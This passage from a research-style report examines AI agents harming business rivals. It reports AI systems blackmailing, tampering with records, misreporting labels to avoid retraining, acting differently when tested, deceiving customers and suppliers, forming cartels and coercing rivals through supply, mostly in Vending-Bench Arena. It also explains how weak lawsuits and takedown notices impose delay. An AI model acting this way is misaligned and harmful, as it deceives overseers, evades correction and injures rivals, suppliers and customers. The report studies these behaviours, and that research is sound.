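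The agents in this scenario acted on a moral objection to their task, which is different from pursuing a sales target too hard. In another scenario, closer to the position of A's agent, the founder of a failing start-up asked an agent to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. An agent may therefore harm outsiders because its principal asks it to. If A's manager told an agent to hide evidence that A's complaint against B was baseless, excessive obedience could be more dangerous than a goal of the agent's own.

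Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

### Do artificial scenarios force bad choices?

The blackmail scenario gave the agent a goal, a deadline, a compromising secret and almost no honest way to succeed. A critic could argue that blackmail was the only interesting move available, and that the results are weak evidence about ordinary business.

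The researchers accept much of this. In a statement quoted by Nolan, they said they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they add that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They called another scenario, in which the agent could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". They had not seen agentic misalignment in real deployments, and Aengus Lynch told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely prevented current systems from taking such actions.

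The researchers defend the experiments by noting that models from different developers behaved alike, which suggests a general weakness. Some models also wrote that blackmail was unethical before choosing it. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. One would expect the reverse if the model blackmailed only because it recognised an exercise. But the comparison relies on the model's own account of what it believed, and a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason.

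Later work by Lynch and colleagues supports this concern. They report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Artificial scenarios can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

One of the 2026 experiments, by Lynch and colleagues, addresses the complaint about forced choices more directly because it gave models an option to decline. Models read transcripts in which another model had refused on ethical grounds, then judged whether it had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Several Claude models sometimes gave the false label "compliant", at a rate of 4.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the prompt instead attached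 the training penalty to "compliant", false labels fell to 3.3% or less. The models usually responded honestly, but the expected consequences of a label influenced some of their answers.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation partly supports the critics, because it implies that a dramatic prompt can cause dramatic behaviour. But disputes between real firms can also contain threats, deadlines and embarrassing emails, so an agent that blackmails because its situation resembles a thriller would be dangerous there too.

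### Training that rewards winning

A developer can also encourage unfair methods by training an agent on its successes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

In the sales task, a model received a real product description from Amazon and wrote two competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal histories, commented on each pitch and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The elections and social media tasks worked the same way, with simulated voters and users.

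El and Zou measured success by comparing each trained model with its untrained version on new products, candidates and stories. To measure deception, they asked GPT-4o to check each message against the original description, biography or article. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. Human judgments matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 sales pitches.

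The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
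| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to remain truthful. The increases in sales were small. Llama won about 59 more comparisons per thousand than an even split but produced only about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, so most of its success must have come from something other than the false claims that GPT-4o detected. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% relative rise in deception, which makes the two look more closely connected than they are, because the figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The method with the larger sales gain raised deception by only 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks.

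The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic facts instead of personal histories, deception in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in the elections task did not.

Simulated customers might reward qualities that real buyers don't care about. El and Zou tested this on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. El and Zou also argue that simulated buyers will become more realistic as firms let AI agents do their purchasing. The test shows that the pitches were persuasive, but not that buyers would keep choosing them after discovering a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

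The deception in this experiment harms customers but isn't obstruction, because a false claim about A's sensor wins orders without making B's work harder. The models had no way to interfere with a competitor, and during training they competed only against their own alternative drafts. But the training method rewarded winning pitches whether or not they were true. If a developer trained a purchasing or legal agent on the orders its firm won, and the agent sometimes won by delaying B with a baseless complaint, the same method would train it to file more such complaints.

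## How can lawsuits and official complaints be used against a rival?

Even a baseless complaint forces B to pay lawyers and take engineers away from their work, and B often has to wait for a decision before it can sell, build or publish something. How much A gains depends on what each firm has to spend and how long the delay lasts.

### How a weak claim does harm

Suppose A sues B over a patent on a circuit that B's sensor probably doesn't use. During discovery in an American court, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, so B has to search years of emails and design files. Unless the judge restricts who may read those files, A's staff could also learn how B's sensor works. Hospitals may postpone orders until they know whether B can keep supplying them, and investors may hold back money for B's next product.

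A can also ask for an injunction, a court order that would stop B from selling the sensor. An injunction before trial would hurt B most, but A is unlikely to get one with a weak claim. American judges consider how likely the applicant is to win the case, and usually require the applicant to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. B's lawyers have to oppose even a weak request at short notice.

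Complaints to public officials cost less than lawsuits. A could object to the planning application for B's new factory, or tell the medical regulator that B's sensor gives false readings. Officials may delay an approval while they investigate, and the objector usually pays little or nothing if they find no problem.

Copyright takedown notices work faster still. Under American law, a company that hosts other people's material online avoids liability for copyright infringement if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. So if A claims that B's online manual copies its own, the host will usually take the manual down before a judge reviews the claim. B can send a counter-notice, but the host then normally waits at least ten business days before restoring the manual. B may lose an order if a hospital is choosing between the two sensors while the manual is down.

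### What a weak suit is worth

In an invented example, firm A's patent claim against rival B has a 5% chance of winning $1 million, so it is worth $50,000 on average. Suing costs A $200,000 and defending costs B $400,000, and each firm pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. Counting only A's likely winnings and legal costs, the suit loses A $150,000 on average.

Now suppose the suit also delays B's new sensor by four months, and each month of delay brings A $60,000 in extra profit. The delay is worth $240,000 to A, which turns an average loss of $150,000 from the suit into an average gain of $90,000. The suit is obstruction because A would not sue without the delay. It is profitable if the delay exceeds two and a half months.

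B may prefer to pay A to drop the case. Leaving aside its losses from the delay, B would pay up to $450,000, which covers the cost of its defence and the $50,000 it expects to lose in court. A would accept anything above $90,000. If they split the difference, they settle for $270,000.

If A's agent does most of the legal work and cuts A's cost to $30,000, the suit gains A $20,000 even if it causes no delay. If B's agent also cuts the cost of defending to $60,000, the most B would pay to settle falls from $450,000 to $110,000. But with the delay, the cheaper suit is worth $260,000 to A, so A would reject $110,000 and keep suing. The firms would settle only if the delay cost B at least another $150,000. When legal work is cheap for both firms, the delay is most of what is at stake, so faster courts would protect B better than lower legal costs would.

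### When a threat to sue is credible

Without the delay, and at the original costs, A would lose money by going to trial, but B may still pay to settle. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains why with a numerical example. A plaintiff spends $25 to file a claim and would have to spend another $100 on a trial for a 1% chance of winning $1,000, so it would never go to trial. But the defendant loses the full $1,000 by default unless it spends $200 on a defence, so if the plaintiff demands $180, paying is the cheapest option. By the same reasoning, B would pay up to $400,000 to settle a suit that A would drop as soon as B defended itself.

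This works only if the defendant has to spend a lot before the plaintiff spends much. Bebchuk (1987) argues in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* that in many cases this condition isn't met, and that the defendant may settle anyway because it can't tell whether the plaintiff is bluffing. B doesn't know how strong A thinks its case is or how little A's agent costs to run, so it may make an offer in case A is willing to go to trial.

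In Bebchuk's model, higher trial costs on either side make a settlement offer more likely and larger. A higher share of bluffers makes offers less likely and smaller, even for plaintiffs with good claims, and more of those plaintiffs have to go to trial. If agents sent out large numbers of weak claims, an honest patent holder would find it harder to settle.

A may not need to file a lawsuit. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (2018) models demands made before any suit, where anyone can make a demand and only the sender knows how good its claim is. The typical case is a patent threat from a company that owns patents but makes no products. An agent that writes demand letters at almost no cost would let A make similar demands.

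Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, explains why a threat to sue can be credible even when suing costs more than the claim is worth. He does not assume that the defendant is uninformed. His explanation is that litigation costs are spread over time. Grundfest and Huang (2006), in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, restate his example of a claim worth 100 that costs each side 140 to litigate. A plaintiff who had to commit the whole 140 at the start would not sue. If each side instead spends 70 in each of two stages, a plaintiff who reaches the second stage would spend another 70 to win 100, so the threat to continue is credible. At that point the plaintiff would accept 30 or more and the defendant would pay up to 170, and they settle halfway, at 100. Because the plaintiff can expect that 100 after spending the first 70, the threat to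 sue is also credible at the outset, and the defendant pays 100 immediately.

The same thing happens if A's suit has five equal stages, each costing A $40,000 and B $80,000. In the last stage, A would spend $40,000 to win $50,000, and the firms would settle for $70,000. The settlement is $20,000 higher at each earlier stage, so at the outset B would pay $150,000 to end a suit that would lose A $150,000 at trial, even with no gain from delay.

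This threat can fail if the defence is cheap. If B's whole defence cost $60,000, or $12,000 a stage, the last-stage settlement would be only $36,000. A wouldn't spend $40,000 to reach that stage, so it would give up earlier and B would pay nothing. If A's total cost had also fallen, to $30,000, the threat would still work, but B would pay only $65,000.

Grundfest and Huang add that a plaintiff learns as the case goes on and can quit after bad news. In one of their examples, a ruling halfway through makes a claim worth either 400 or minus 200, an average of 100. Because the plaintiff can drop the case after a bad ruling, it settles for 200. Uncertainty may not help the plaintiff if the possible outcomes are closer together. If the ruling in Bebchuk's example made the claim worth either 135 or 65, the plaintiff would have no credible threat.

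Paying legal costs in advance also strengthens a threat to go to trial. Rasmusen gives the example of a firm whose lawyer draws a flat salary and has nothing else to do, so a trial costs the firm little extra. An agent on a fixed monthly subscription would put A in much the same position.

All these models assume that plaintiffs drop a suit once it no longer pays. *Litigation with negative expected value suits* (Deck, Pecorino and Solomon, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which plaintiffs dropped losing suits only three-quarters of the time, and defendants turned down revealing demands less often than the theory predicts. B would therefore be unwise to ignore a threat just because carrying it out would be irrational. A language-model agent might be no quicker to drop a suit than these people were.

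### Making the loser pay

In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, nuisance suits disappear if the loser has to pay both sides' costs, as in Britain. B can then defend itself for free against a plaintiff who will withdraw, so it has no reason to pay a settlement. A would also lose money by suing to cause delay. At the original costs, A would have a 95% chance of owing $600,000. Its average loss would be $520,000, or $280,000 after counting the value of the delay.

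But this protection depends on legal work being expensive. If A's costs fell to $30,000 and B's to $60,000, the loser would owe only $90,000. A would then lose $35,500 on average without counting the value of the delay, and gain $204,500 when it is counted. Bebchuk and Chang reach a similar result in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*. Plaintiffs who are unsure whether they will win may bring frivolous suits under either the American or the British rule if litigation costs are small enough compared with the amount at stake.

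Rosenberg and Shavell later suggested letting a defendant bar courts from enforcing any settlement, which would make it pointless to sue just to get one. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objected that this would also hurt honest plaintiffs. In one of Rosenberg and Shavell's own examples from 1985, a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 on a trial. The claim is good, but the trial would cost more than the expected award of $210, so the plaintiff needs a settlement to make suing worthwhile. The proposal also wouldn't stop A if A is suing to cause delay.

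### When a lawsuit breaks competition law

American antitrust law generally lets people petition the government, even to hurt a competitor. Lawyers call this protection Noerr-Pennington immunity, partly after a 1961 case in which railroads campaigned for laws that would harm trucking firms. It covers lawsuits as well as lobbying, but not "sham" petitioning, which aims to hurt a competitor through the official process itself, whatever the outcome.

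The Supreme Court set out the test for a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). The owners of a Palm Springs hotel rented videodiscs to guests. Columbia and seven other film studios, which licensed films to hotels through a cable system, sued them for copyright infringement and lost. The owners argued that the suit was a sham to keep them out of the market.

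The Court's test has two steps. The suit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". A court may examine whether the plaintiff meant to interfere with a competitor's business through the process itself only if the suit meets that condition. The studios' suit was not baseless, because other courts had ruled for copyright owners in similar cases. The hotel's owners therefore could not investigate whether the possible damages were too small to justify the cost of suing.

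Because of this order, evidence of A's motive may not matter. Suppose its agent's log contains the line "we will probably lose, but the case will delay B until spring". The line is irrelevant if a reasonable firm could have hoped to win. Whether a 5% chance of winning is enough depends on why it is so low. A claim that contradicts settled law would probably fail the test, while a long shot on an open legal question could pass. If B proves that the lawsuit is a sham, it must still prove the rest of its antitrust case. *Noerr-Pennington* (2014), an article from an American law firm, describes the sham exception as narrow.

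Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the wording too broad. He wrote that a suit might have some trivial chance of success and still be unreasonable to bring. But he too was reluctant to infer wrongdoing from a single doubtful case, since every litigant presumably means to harm its opponent.

A series of filings is easier to challenge than a single one. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), trucking firms had allegedly opposed their competitors' licence applications one after another, regardless of merit. The Supreme Court held that a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims can amount to abuse of the courts and agencies. Some appeals courts have since judged such a series as a whole, asking whether the firm filed without regard to the merits. Under that test, one or two successes don't excuse the rest. An agent that objected to every application B made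 would fit this description well, and its instructions could be used as evidence.

The European Union's equivalent rule is also narrow, and it applies only to firms that dominate their market. Under the test an EU court applied in *ITT Promedia v Commission* (1998), the complainant must prove both that nobody could reasonably see the lawsuit as an attempt to assert a right, so that it serves only to harass, and that it is part of a plan to eliminate competition.

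Courts can punish baseless filings without an antitrust case. Under Rule 11 in American federal courts, signing a filing certifies that the signer has made reasonable inquiries, that the claims have a basis in law and that the purpose isn't to harass or delay. But the other side must usually give 21 days' notice before asking for sanctions, and the signer can avoid them by withdrawing the filing in that time. Under American law, a sender who knowingly makes a misrepresentation in a takedown notice must pay damages. It is unclear how a court would apply "knowingly" to a notice that an agent wrote and no person read.

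### What AI has done to court filings so far

Most of the evidence concerns people who sue without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. People representing themselves had long accounted for about 11% of cases, but their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* also reports that Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries per court in the first 180 days of self-represented plaintiffs' cases was 158% above the average before AI. The length of cases had hardly changed, so there is no sign yet of the longer delays that A would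 want.

An increase in filings doesn't necessarily mean that they are weaker. In Vermont, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100, and nearly all the growth came from people asking a court to make the immigration service process long-delayed applications. Still, *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that greater use of AI was associated with more dismissals (61.1% compared with 53.6%) and no increase in wins. Many of the complaints with signs of AI came from first-time filers, so habitual litigants can't account for all of them. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* more hopefully suggests, based on Shah and Levy's findings, that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer. But Levy told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still very rarely win.

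The share may be higher in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford study of two California counties, which found signs of AI in over a third of the civil suits filed in 2026, excluding debt collection cases. The researchers had to adjust their detector for legal language because its many stock phrases can confuse such tools.

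AI-written filings come closest to obstruction in their effect on opponents. Lawyers told Futurism (*MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*) that floods of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. In these cases, drafting became cheaper for one side while answering became more expensive for the other, which is the worst combination for B in the worked example. These are lawyers' accounts of particular cases, and nobody has measured how common such cases are.

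AI-generated filings are also adding to judges' workloads. In *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge told Law360 that a litigant who once filed one or two motions can now file "10 motions in 20 minutes". California had already added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants in 2026 as in 2022. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint had failed. He came back with a typed one and 50 further documents, which he had produced with ChatGPT and Claude. The chief judge dismissed the case and ordered staff to shred anything else the man sent. A federal appeals court has also warned people without lawyers that they are responsible for false citations that AI puts in their filings.

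None of this shows firms using AI to obstruct competitors. Shah and Levy found no increase in self-represented filings in patent or securities cases, which need long, specialised work. But cases with lawyers now have 23% more docket entries each, which suggests that law firms are using AI too.

### Who has to sign

An AI agent can't file a federal lawsuit for A by itself, because a company can appear in an American federal court only through a licensed lawyer. The lawyer has to sign the papers and answers for them under Rule 11, but not every lawyer is careful. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad It’s Threatening Courts'*, reports that three Florida appeal judges rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

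A company can send demand letters, takedown notices and many complaints to regulators without a lawyer. A takedown notice requires only an electronic signature from someone with authority to act for the copyright owner, and an agent with access to A's email account could easily fill in the form. If A's managers want a person to check every accusation against B, they will have to require it themselves.

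Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI agent started a lawsuit or official complaint against its principal's rival without being asked. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside. The filing would carry a lawyer's or manager's name, and B would need A's internal records to find out that the agent had proposed it.

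## How can prices, supply and access be used against a rival?

A can also raise B's costs without the judge or official that a lawsuit needs to impose a delay. An agent with a payment account can buy up the parts B needs or pay B's suppliers to stop serving B. If B depends on something A sells, A's agent can withhold it or threaten to.

### Shutting a rival out of supply

Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) explains how a firm can raise its rivals' costs through contracts with suppliers. The firm pays a supplier to charge the firm's rivals more or refuse to sell to them. Such an agreement can be valuable even if the firm buys none of the supplier's goods. Krattenmaker and Salop mention early contracts in which power companies promised Alcoa, the aluminium producer, not to supply electricity to other aluminium makers.

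These contracts can raise B's costs in several ways. If A ties up the cheapest chip makers, B has to turn to more expensive ones. If A ties up a large part of the supply, other buyers bid up the price of what is left. The few chip makers still free to serve B may find it easier to raise prices together, and A could organise them to do so. Krattenmaker and Salop also ask whether a firm can raise its own price once its rivals' costs go up, which is less likely when it has many competitors.

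In the worked example, A and B each make 30 sensors at a unit cost of 10 and earn 900. Suppose the cheapest chip maker earns 3 on each chip, and A pays it to stop selling to B. B then has to use another chip that raises its unit cost to 25, so A's profit rises by 325, as before. The chip maker now sells 35 chips instead of 60 and loses 75 in profit. Any payment between 75 and 325 leaves both A and the chip maker better off.

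But B would lose 500 without the chips, so it would make the chip maker a higher counter-offer to keep them coming. A's plan therefore fails unless B finds out too late or can't raise the money.

The result is different if B has no substitute for the chip. Shutting B out would then leave A as the only seller, with a profit of 2,025. A would gain 1,125 and B would lose its entire profit of 900, so A could outbid B even after compensating the chip maker for lost sales. Exclusion is hardest for a rival to resist when the input has no substitute, because one seller earns more than two competing sellers earn together.

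A could also buy the chips itself. Suppose only 60 are for sale this quarter, at 5 each. A buys them all, makes 45 sensors and leaves 15 chips in its warehouse. The spare chips cost it 75, and it still earns 1,950. This fails if the chip makers notice and raise their price. An agent placing many small orders at once might be harder to notice than a purchasing manager placing one large order.

Firm A may sign an exclusive contract with a chip maker for reasons unrelated to obstructing its rival, B. A may want a steady supply, and the chip maker can safely build a bigger factory if it knows A will buy its whole output. The contract is ordinary competition if A would sign it even when B could buy an equally good chip elsewhere at the same price.

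### When a threat to cut off supply is credible

Now suppose A makes the chip itself and earns 5 on each one B buys. A's profit is 900 from sensors and 150 from chips, or 1,050 in total. If B's unit cost would rise to 25 without A's chip, A would earn 1,225 after cutting B off. That is 175 more than it earns now, so its threat to cut B off is credible.

If B could get a similar chip for only 5 more, cutting B off would reduce A's profit by 47, to about 1,003. B could then safely ignore A's threat to cut it off if it knew that A cared only about profit. The threat becomes credible once losing A's chip would raise B's unit cost by about 7.

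A may earn more by threatening to cut B off than by doing it. If a cut-off would cost B 500 and gain A 175, both firms would prefer any deal in which B gives up something worth between 175 and 500 to a cut-off. A could ask for a higher chip price or tell B what to charge hospitals.

This gives A a reason to make B dependent before it demands anything. If A sells its chips at a discount for a year, B may let its contract with another supplier lapse and design its next sensor around A's chip. B could then no longer ignore A's threat and buy elsewhere, as it could have at the start of the year.

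An agent with a relative objective might cut B off even when A would lose money. In the case where A loses 47, B loses 189, so an agent that values each dollar B loses at more than 25 cents would still cut B off.

People have already made such decisions in the AI industry. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive said it had received less than five days' notice. In August 2026 OpenAI told Cursor, another coding tool, that it planned to end its supply after SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX's AI arm develops the competing Grok models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes 12 November as the shutoff date, about eleven weeks after the announcement.

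Both suppliers gave up revenue from a customer. The harm from such a cut-off depends on how good the competing models are and how quickly the customer can switch, so eleven weeks' notice does much less damage than five days'. Neither decision was necessarily obstruction. A developer may fear that a rival will study its models through a subsidiary's account, and would then refuse to sell even if losing access did the subsidiary no harm.

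### Supply and threats in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, the start-up behind the agent-run shops and cafés, also tests agents in simulated businesses. Its single-player test gives an agent $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. To make as much money as it can, the agent finds suppliers, negotiates prices, orders stock and answers complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

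The Arena's prompt gives agents a strong reason to harm their competitors, because an agent can succeed by making them poorer. The prompt, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, instructs each agent to "maximize your profits relative to theirs" and states that only the most profitable agents will continue operating after a year, while the others face shutdown.

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. This was hard bargaining rather than obstruction, because Opus profited from the sale itself.

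An early version of Mythos Preview, competing with Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supply to dictate the competitor's prices. A could exploit B's dependence on A's chips in the same way. The model also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for. According to Anthropic, neither of the other models did anything similar.

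This shows that a model can arrive at the strategy without being told to use it, but not how often it would. Andon Labs tested a version of the model that Anthropic changed before release. Anthropic expects the final version to behave at least modestly better because it did so in other tests, but few of those tests combined long tasks with several agents.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 was less deceptive and power-seeking than earlier models, and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found power-seeking again in Claude Fable 5, which planned to sell stock to a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan is evidence only of what the model considered, and Fable 5 finished Vending-Bench Arena behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

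In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. Each agent wrote under a human name and knew that the others were AI models, but not which ones. The agents could complain to a "management" address, which acknowledged every complaint but acted on none.

Opus 5 again moved into wholesale. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 offered competitors discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. This is like A selling B cheap chips on the condition that B charges hospitals more. B would accept if the discount was worth more than the sales it lost by raising prices, and the hospitals would bear the cost.

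Opus 5's average balance was $11,182 over five runs of the single-player test, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard. Vending Times (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) present that figure as its average balance in the competition. The figure doesn't measure how well Opus 5 did against its competitors, so these reports make it look more successful in this round than the evidence supports.

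### Collusion instead of conflict

Firms that can harm each other also have a reason to make peace, and they may include prices in the deal. In the sensor market, A and B earn the most together if each makes 22.5 sensors instead of 30. The price then rises from 40 to 55, and each firm's profit rises from 900 to 1,012.5. The hospitals' consumer surplus falls by 787.5, compared with 287.5 when A obstructed B, so the deal hurts hospitals more than the obstruction did.

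Each firm is tempted to cheat on the agreement. If B keeps to 22.5 sensors and A makes 33.75, B earns about 759 that quarter and A earns about 1,139, which is 127 more than under the agreement. If B responds by returning to 30 sensors for good, A earns 112.5 less in every later quarter than under the agreement. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the agreement would otherwise have lasted at least two more quarters.

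A known final quarter should undermine a price agreement between two firms, because neither can punish cheating once that quarter is over. If both expect cheating in the last quarter, they have no reason to keep to the agreement in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The Arena's year has a known end, but agents there still agreed on prices.

The agreements didn't always last. In the July round, all three agents paid $1.50 for a bottle of water. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If customers buy the cheapest bottle, Sol took all its competitors' customers by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. Opus 5's water sales did fall to zero overnight.

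Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day, which removed Sol's advantage. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it considered the price cut competitive rather than fraudulent. Sol then complained to management about Opus 5 and demanded that it be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

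Over the six games of that round, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements with its competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Inc. Russia also reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every game, and sometimes planned to undercut the agreed prices while still negotiating them.

These counts are a poor measure of harm, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break, and customers usually benefit when a cartel collapses. Secretly breaking an agreement can still obstruct a competitor. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site that summarises other reports, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which both competitors undercut it. An agent in that position loses sales because it is still acting as if the agreement holds.

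Models also differ in how readily they propose cartels. In the five Arena games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

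Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to reach an agreement. But even after Andon Labs accounted for the total number of emails, Fable 5 still sent emails about coordination at more than double the rate of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. When sellers have equal costs and meet only once, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to cost. Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents play repeatedly, each paying the same wholesale price and aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private message channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

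The researchers then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Equal prices don't prove collusion by themselves, because firms competing hard to sell the same product also end up charging the same. Judging whether the agents colluded requires knowing how far their prices stayed above cost. Still, a firm can't rely on blocking messages between agents to prevent collusion, because a public price list can carry much of the same information.

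Cooperation between agents can also break down because they are similar. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If A and B rent the same model, their agents could abandon a truce on the same day.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in the four games of the latest Arena round. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models deceived suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms already agreed with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Agents that leave their competitors alone may still treat other firms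 badly. Four games can't show whether these models would refuse a cartel if a more persistent partner proposed one.

### How far the Arena's conditions explain the behaviour

An agent makes many decisions in a simulated year, but they aren't independent, because one early email can shape all the trading that follows. Six games are therefore closer to six observations than to thousands. Each model's behaviour also depends on its opponents, since an agent can't form a cartel alone or supply a competitor that refuses to buy.

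The prompt probably matters too, because it combines a relative objective with a threat of shutdown, and a real firm might use neither. A useful test would be to instruct the same models to maximise their own profit, without the threat, and compare how often they form cartels or try to control a competitor's supply. Misconduct is also less risky when management never intervenes. B could take a real complaint to a court or a regulator, and A's agent would have to expect that.

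Many of the agents knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that takes the Arena for a game may see its competitors as willing players, and deceiving them as no worse than bluffing at poker.

But this doesn't explain everything Fable 5 did. It called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and a model that thought nothing in the simulation mattered would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the acts that are easy to detect rather than those that do the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

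Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has established that current models do, Inc. Russia reports. This is a good reason not to dismiss the results, though it doesn't show that a model would behave the same way with real customers. A firm can use the Arena to find strategies it should check for in its own agents, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

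A model can also do well in a general safety assessment and badly in the Arena. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models days before Andon Labs published the July results. Both findings could be correct, because most assessments don't make a model compete against other agents for a year.

### Measuring harm to rivals in CEO Arena

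The Arena's final balances don't show how much an agent harmed its competitors. A low balance for Kimi K3, for example, could mean that Opus 5 misled it or that Kimi was bad at running a vending machine. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what Kimi would have earned against a different competitor.

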